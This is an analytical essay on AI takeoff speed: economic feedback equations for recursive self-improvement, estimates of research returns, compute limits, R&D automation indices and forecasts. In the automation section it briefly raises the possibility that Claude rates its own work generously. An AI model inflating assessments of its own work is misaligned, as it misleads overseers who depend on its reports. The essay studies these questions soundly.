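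Past data are even weaker evidence about a threshold that no system has yet reached. Measurements of a chain reaction at multiplication factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would show smooth progress, and only someone who understood the physics would know that the reaction grows exponentially above 1. Yudkowsky's threshold for AI is a conjecture, as is Christiano's claim that competition will remove large jumps. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by giving successive models the same tasks many times and scoring each step. If success rates on single steps forecast when models can complete whole tasks, sudden gains in those skills should at least be predictable.

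## Feedback models of takeoff

Yudkowsky's threshold for AI self-improvement is a conjecture, but economists' models of research show how such a threshold could arise. In these models, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, while new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty.

### The feedback equation

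Let S be software efficiency, another name for algorithmic efficiency, and let I be research input, such as the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy, and Whitfill and colleagues used it for AI:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β).

The constant θ sets the overall pace. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.

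If people do the research and their number grows steadily, S grows λ/β times as fast as I. Economists call this ratio, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

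growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. An r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 11 per cent shorter than the last, and an r of 0.7 makes it about 35 per cent longer. The table shows how these differences compound if the first doubling takes six months.

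| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |

At r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 55 months. No physical process can do that, so the equation must fail before the 55 months are up. It can still describe the early part of a takeoff.

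In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design even better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. But full automation of research might not be enough to cause one, because under the equation, if r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware slows down even when AI does all the work.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how much it speeds up also depends on λ. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes only about 6 per cent less time than the last.

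### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the equation to several kinds of software, including SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming software, which finds the best plan under constraints.

| Field | Period | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013 to 2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
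| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015 to 2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997 to 2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. The best data are for Stockfish, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress and used the number of people publishing papers as the research input. Those estimates therefore depend heavily on the starting assumptions and on which papers are counted.

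A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish this gives 2.4, almost three times the full estimate. The shortcut works only when growth is in a steady state, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that existing estimates for language models also leave a substantial chance that r is above 1. They consider the data weak and the equation a poor description of AI research, and they think deliberate experiments would teach us more than further fits to old data. That seems right, since four of the five intervals in the table include values both below and above 1, so they don't show whether growth would speed up.

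### Compute for experiments

The calculation on fixed hardware assumes that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research input. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

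How much this matters depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with the formula

I = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is research labour, E is compute for experiments and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution. A high σ means that one input can easily replace the other. The table shows what happens to research input when labour rises and compute for experiments stays fixed.

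| σ | 10 times as much labour | 1,000 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the input | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

With σ = 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the research input, however many are added, so a takeoff driven by software alone would start but quickly stall.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should shift strongly towards compute when it becomes relatively cheap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as training runs do.

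In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply to the compute objection. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could run more and more experiments on the same chips. In the formula, E would then rise along with L. The reply works if small models are enough to test new ideas. If researchers have to use models close to the frontier, experiments don't need less compute over time, because the frontier advances as fast as efficiency improves.

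The largest past improvements in algorithms mainly helped large training runs, which suggests that better software can't improve AI much without more compute. However, developers may have found such algorithms because they expected more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI researchers with fixed compute might look for ways to improve small runs instead, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

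Mowshowitz quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic that found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding because it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

### How strong the feedback is now

*Economics of recursive self improvement* (Cunningham et al., METR, 2026) notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

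They answer it by multiplying three quantities:

strength of the loop = r × a × b.

Here *a* is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *b* is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one natural-log unit). Progress accelerates by itself if *ab* exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because efficiency and research input both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They put b at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 points. With these values, a has to exceed about 15 per cent per point.

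A rough estimate of *a* comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, whereas Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

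The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But Anson Ho estimates that software efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. The table shows the strength of the loop under different assumptions.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
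| 1.55-fold (Redwood Research's guess) | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and it fits badly with other data. If b were 6.5, and efficiency grew tenfold and training compute fivefold a year, the index would rise by about 25 points a year, but the public frontier has risen by only 14 or 15. The value of b is also uncertain. The comparison of Llama models suggests that ten times as much compute adds about ten points, not 15, which would raise the threshold for a to about 22 per cent.

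The loop was therefore probably too weak in mid-2026 to sustain an acceleration by itself. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and there are signs of one. In a test of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls its calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

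#### Accelerations that stop early

A feedback loop that is strong enough today may later become too weak. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient cuts total compute by almost half, and further improvements to it barely reduce the total. Some methods also have a limit. If a program runs a chip at 50 per cent of its top speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

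Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of models. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents quickly find the easy improvements, and the returns to further searching then fall sharply. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents' results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

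Acceleration could also be limited to a few skills. AI might become very good at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms but improve slowly at work whose results are hard to check. AI research would then speed up without a similar change in the economy.

#### Feedback through revenue

Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. This feedback loop can be strong even if the software research loop is not. If a company's purchases of compute grow as fast as its revenue, and compute raises ability as much as efficiency does, the loop's strength is b multiplied by the proportional rise in revenue per index point.

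The AI Futures Project's rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points gives a feedback strength of almost exactly 1. That would be enough for acceleration when added to even a modest software loop. But the rule may reflect little more than revenue and points both rising over time.

For the economy as a whole, the same loop is very weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, this expectation implies a loop strength of about 0.001. AI has not yet made the world much richer, but AI companies can still finance rapid growth by taking a larger share of the world's money and chips.

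### Automation measures and forecasts

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's research that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The index measures the share of work, not the speed of progress. If Claude took over 26 per cent of working hours and needed no supervision, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). A share of 50 per cent would double their output and a share of 90 per cent would raise it tenfold, so the last tasks to be automated have the largest effect on output. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed must therefore also reflect help with the 74 per cent of work that Claude doesn't lead, as METR's interviews suggest.

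Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 if the trend continues, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend on the assumed curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 90 per cent around December 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches it in February. How generously Claude rates its own work could also affect the trend.

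Earlier forecasters were more cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, was 8 per cent.

A 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project is much faster. It goes from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. Gan (2026) turns the scenario into equations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and stresses that its numbers are illustrative.

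In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. AI also makes research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff as at the start. The first half of the gain in ability takes about 15 months and the second half only three. One can solve the equations again with either source of growth removed:

| Sources of growth during the takeoff | Length of the takeoff |
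|---|---|
| Growing compute and AI feedback | 18 months |
| AI feedback only | 32 months |
| Growing compute only | 30 months |
| Neither | 81 months |

Feedback and compute growth shorten the takeoff by almost the same amount, so even a forecast that assumes strong feedback may depend as much on continued investment in chips as on the feedback.

### Why steady growth fits both kinds of model

The past record does not show clearly how much feedback there has been, because a model with feedback can also produce steady exponential growth. Let outside inputs, such as people and chips, grow at the rate g_X, and let total research input be X × S^φ. The exponent φ measures how much better software adds to research effort, so the strength of the loop is r × φ. If it is below 1, efficiency settles at the growth rate

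g_S = r × g_X / (1 − r × φ).

This is constant whether or not φ is zero. Two made-up histories with r = 1 show the problem:

| | No feedback (φ = 0) | Partial feedback (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in outside inputs | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Yearly growth in total research input | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3-fold | 3-fold |

Both models perfectly fit data on the growth of total research input and efficiency, so that data alone cannot distinguish them. Separate records of outside inputs would distinguish them, but companies publish little about how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

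Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate the exponents in the original equation. Erdil and colleagues show that when research input and efficiency grow exponentially together, the data can be used to estimate the ratio r but not λ and β separately. In US data for 1948 to 2014, research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations provide about as much information about the two exponents as three independent ones would. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

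A change in outside inputs would be more revealing. Suppose that efficiency is growing threefold a year when the number of people and chips suddenly stops growing. With λ and r both equal to 1, the equation gives these yearly growth factors:

| φ | When inputs stop growing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
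| 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

A self-sustaining feedback loop would be obvious within two years. Moderate feedback would be much harder to tell apart from no feedback, because current efficiency estimates can't reliably distinguish 1.7-fold growth from 2-fold growth.

Several observations would favour a strong feedback over rising inputs alone:

- Ability keeps improving at the same pace or faster after growth in compute and staff slows. The limit on the length of training runs, which developers may reach around 2027, could provide a partial test.
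- Companies that rely heavily on AI agents speed up more than companies whose spending grows as fast but who use agents less. Imas and Garicano's finding that rising inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration points the other way.
- Successive models raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent for each index point, as measured in controlled trials and not by asking staff.
- AI contributes to new kinds of models and training methods as well as to improvements that a program can check.

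Cunningham and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a company gives randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, to test directly whether researchers can replace experiments. Because this would be expensive, they suggest replacing human labour with AI labour, or simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Naam urges Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

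### When companies and governments respond

Even a well-measured relation may fail once people act on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued this in 1976 about the models governments used to choose policies. In earlier decades, inflation had tended to be higher when unemployment was low, which seemed to offer governments a choice between the two. But the relation depended on how much inflation people expected, and policies that accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment changed those expectations. Once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and unemployment no longer stayed low.

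Forecasts of takeoff face the same problem, now called the Lucas critique, because growth in AI depends on decisions about how much to invest and how fast to proceed. Opponents of data centres have already affected the supply of compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecast of rapid takeoff could itself prompt restrictions or persuade investors to spend more.

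Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions, so the model can predict what they will do under new rules. Gan does this for three competing AI companies, each of which chooses how much of its compute to spend on research. A company that goes faster is more likely to win the market, but it bears only part of the added risk of a catastrophe. If all three must follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

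Policies can also have much smaller effects than a simple extrapolation suggests. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute spent on research delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from 18 months to 22, because the companies keep adding chips. The White House Accord of September 2026 has no effect on speed, since it requires safety controls and audits but lets the companies decide how much of their compute goes to research.

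These results depend on how strongly the companies respond to competition, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the strength of that response so that the companies in the model would spend half their compute on research, but that share is also an assumption. In some variants, including those with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of response produces that share.
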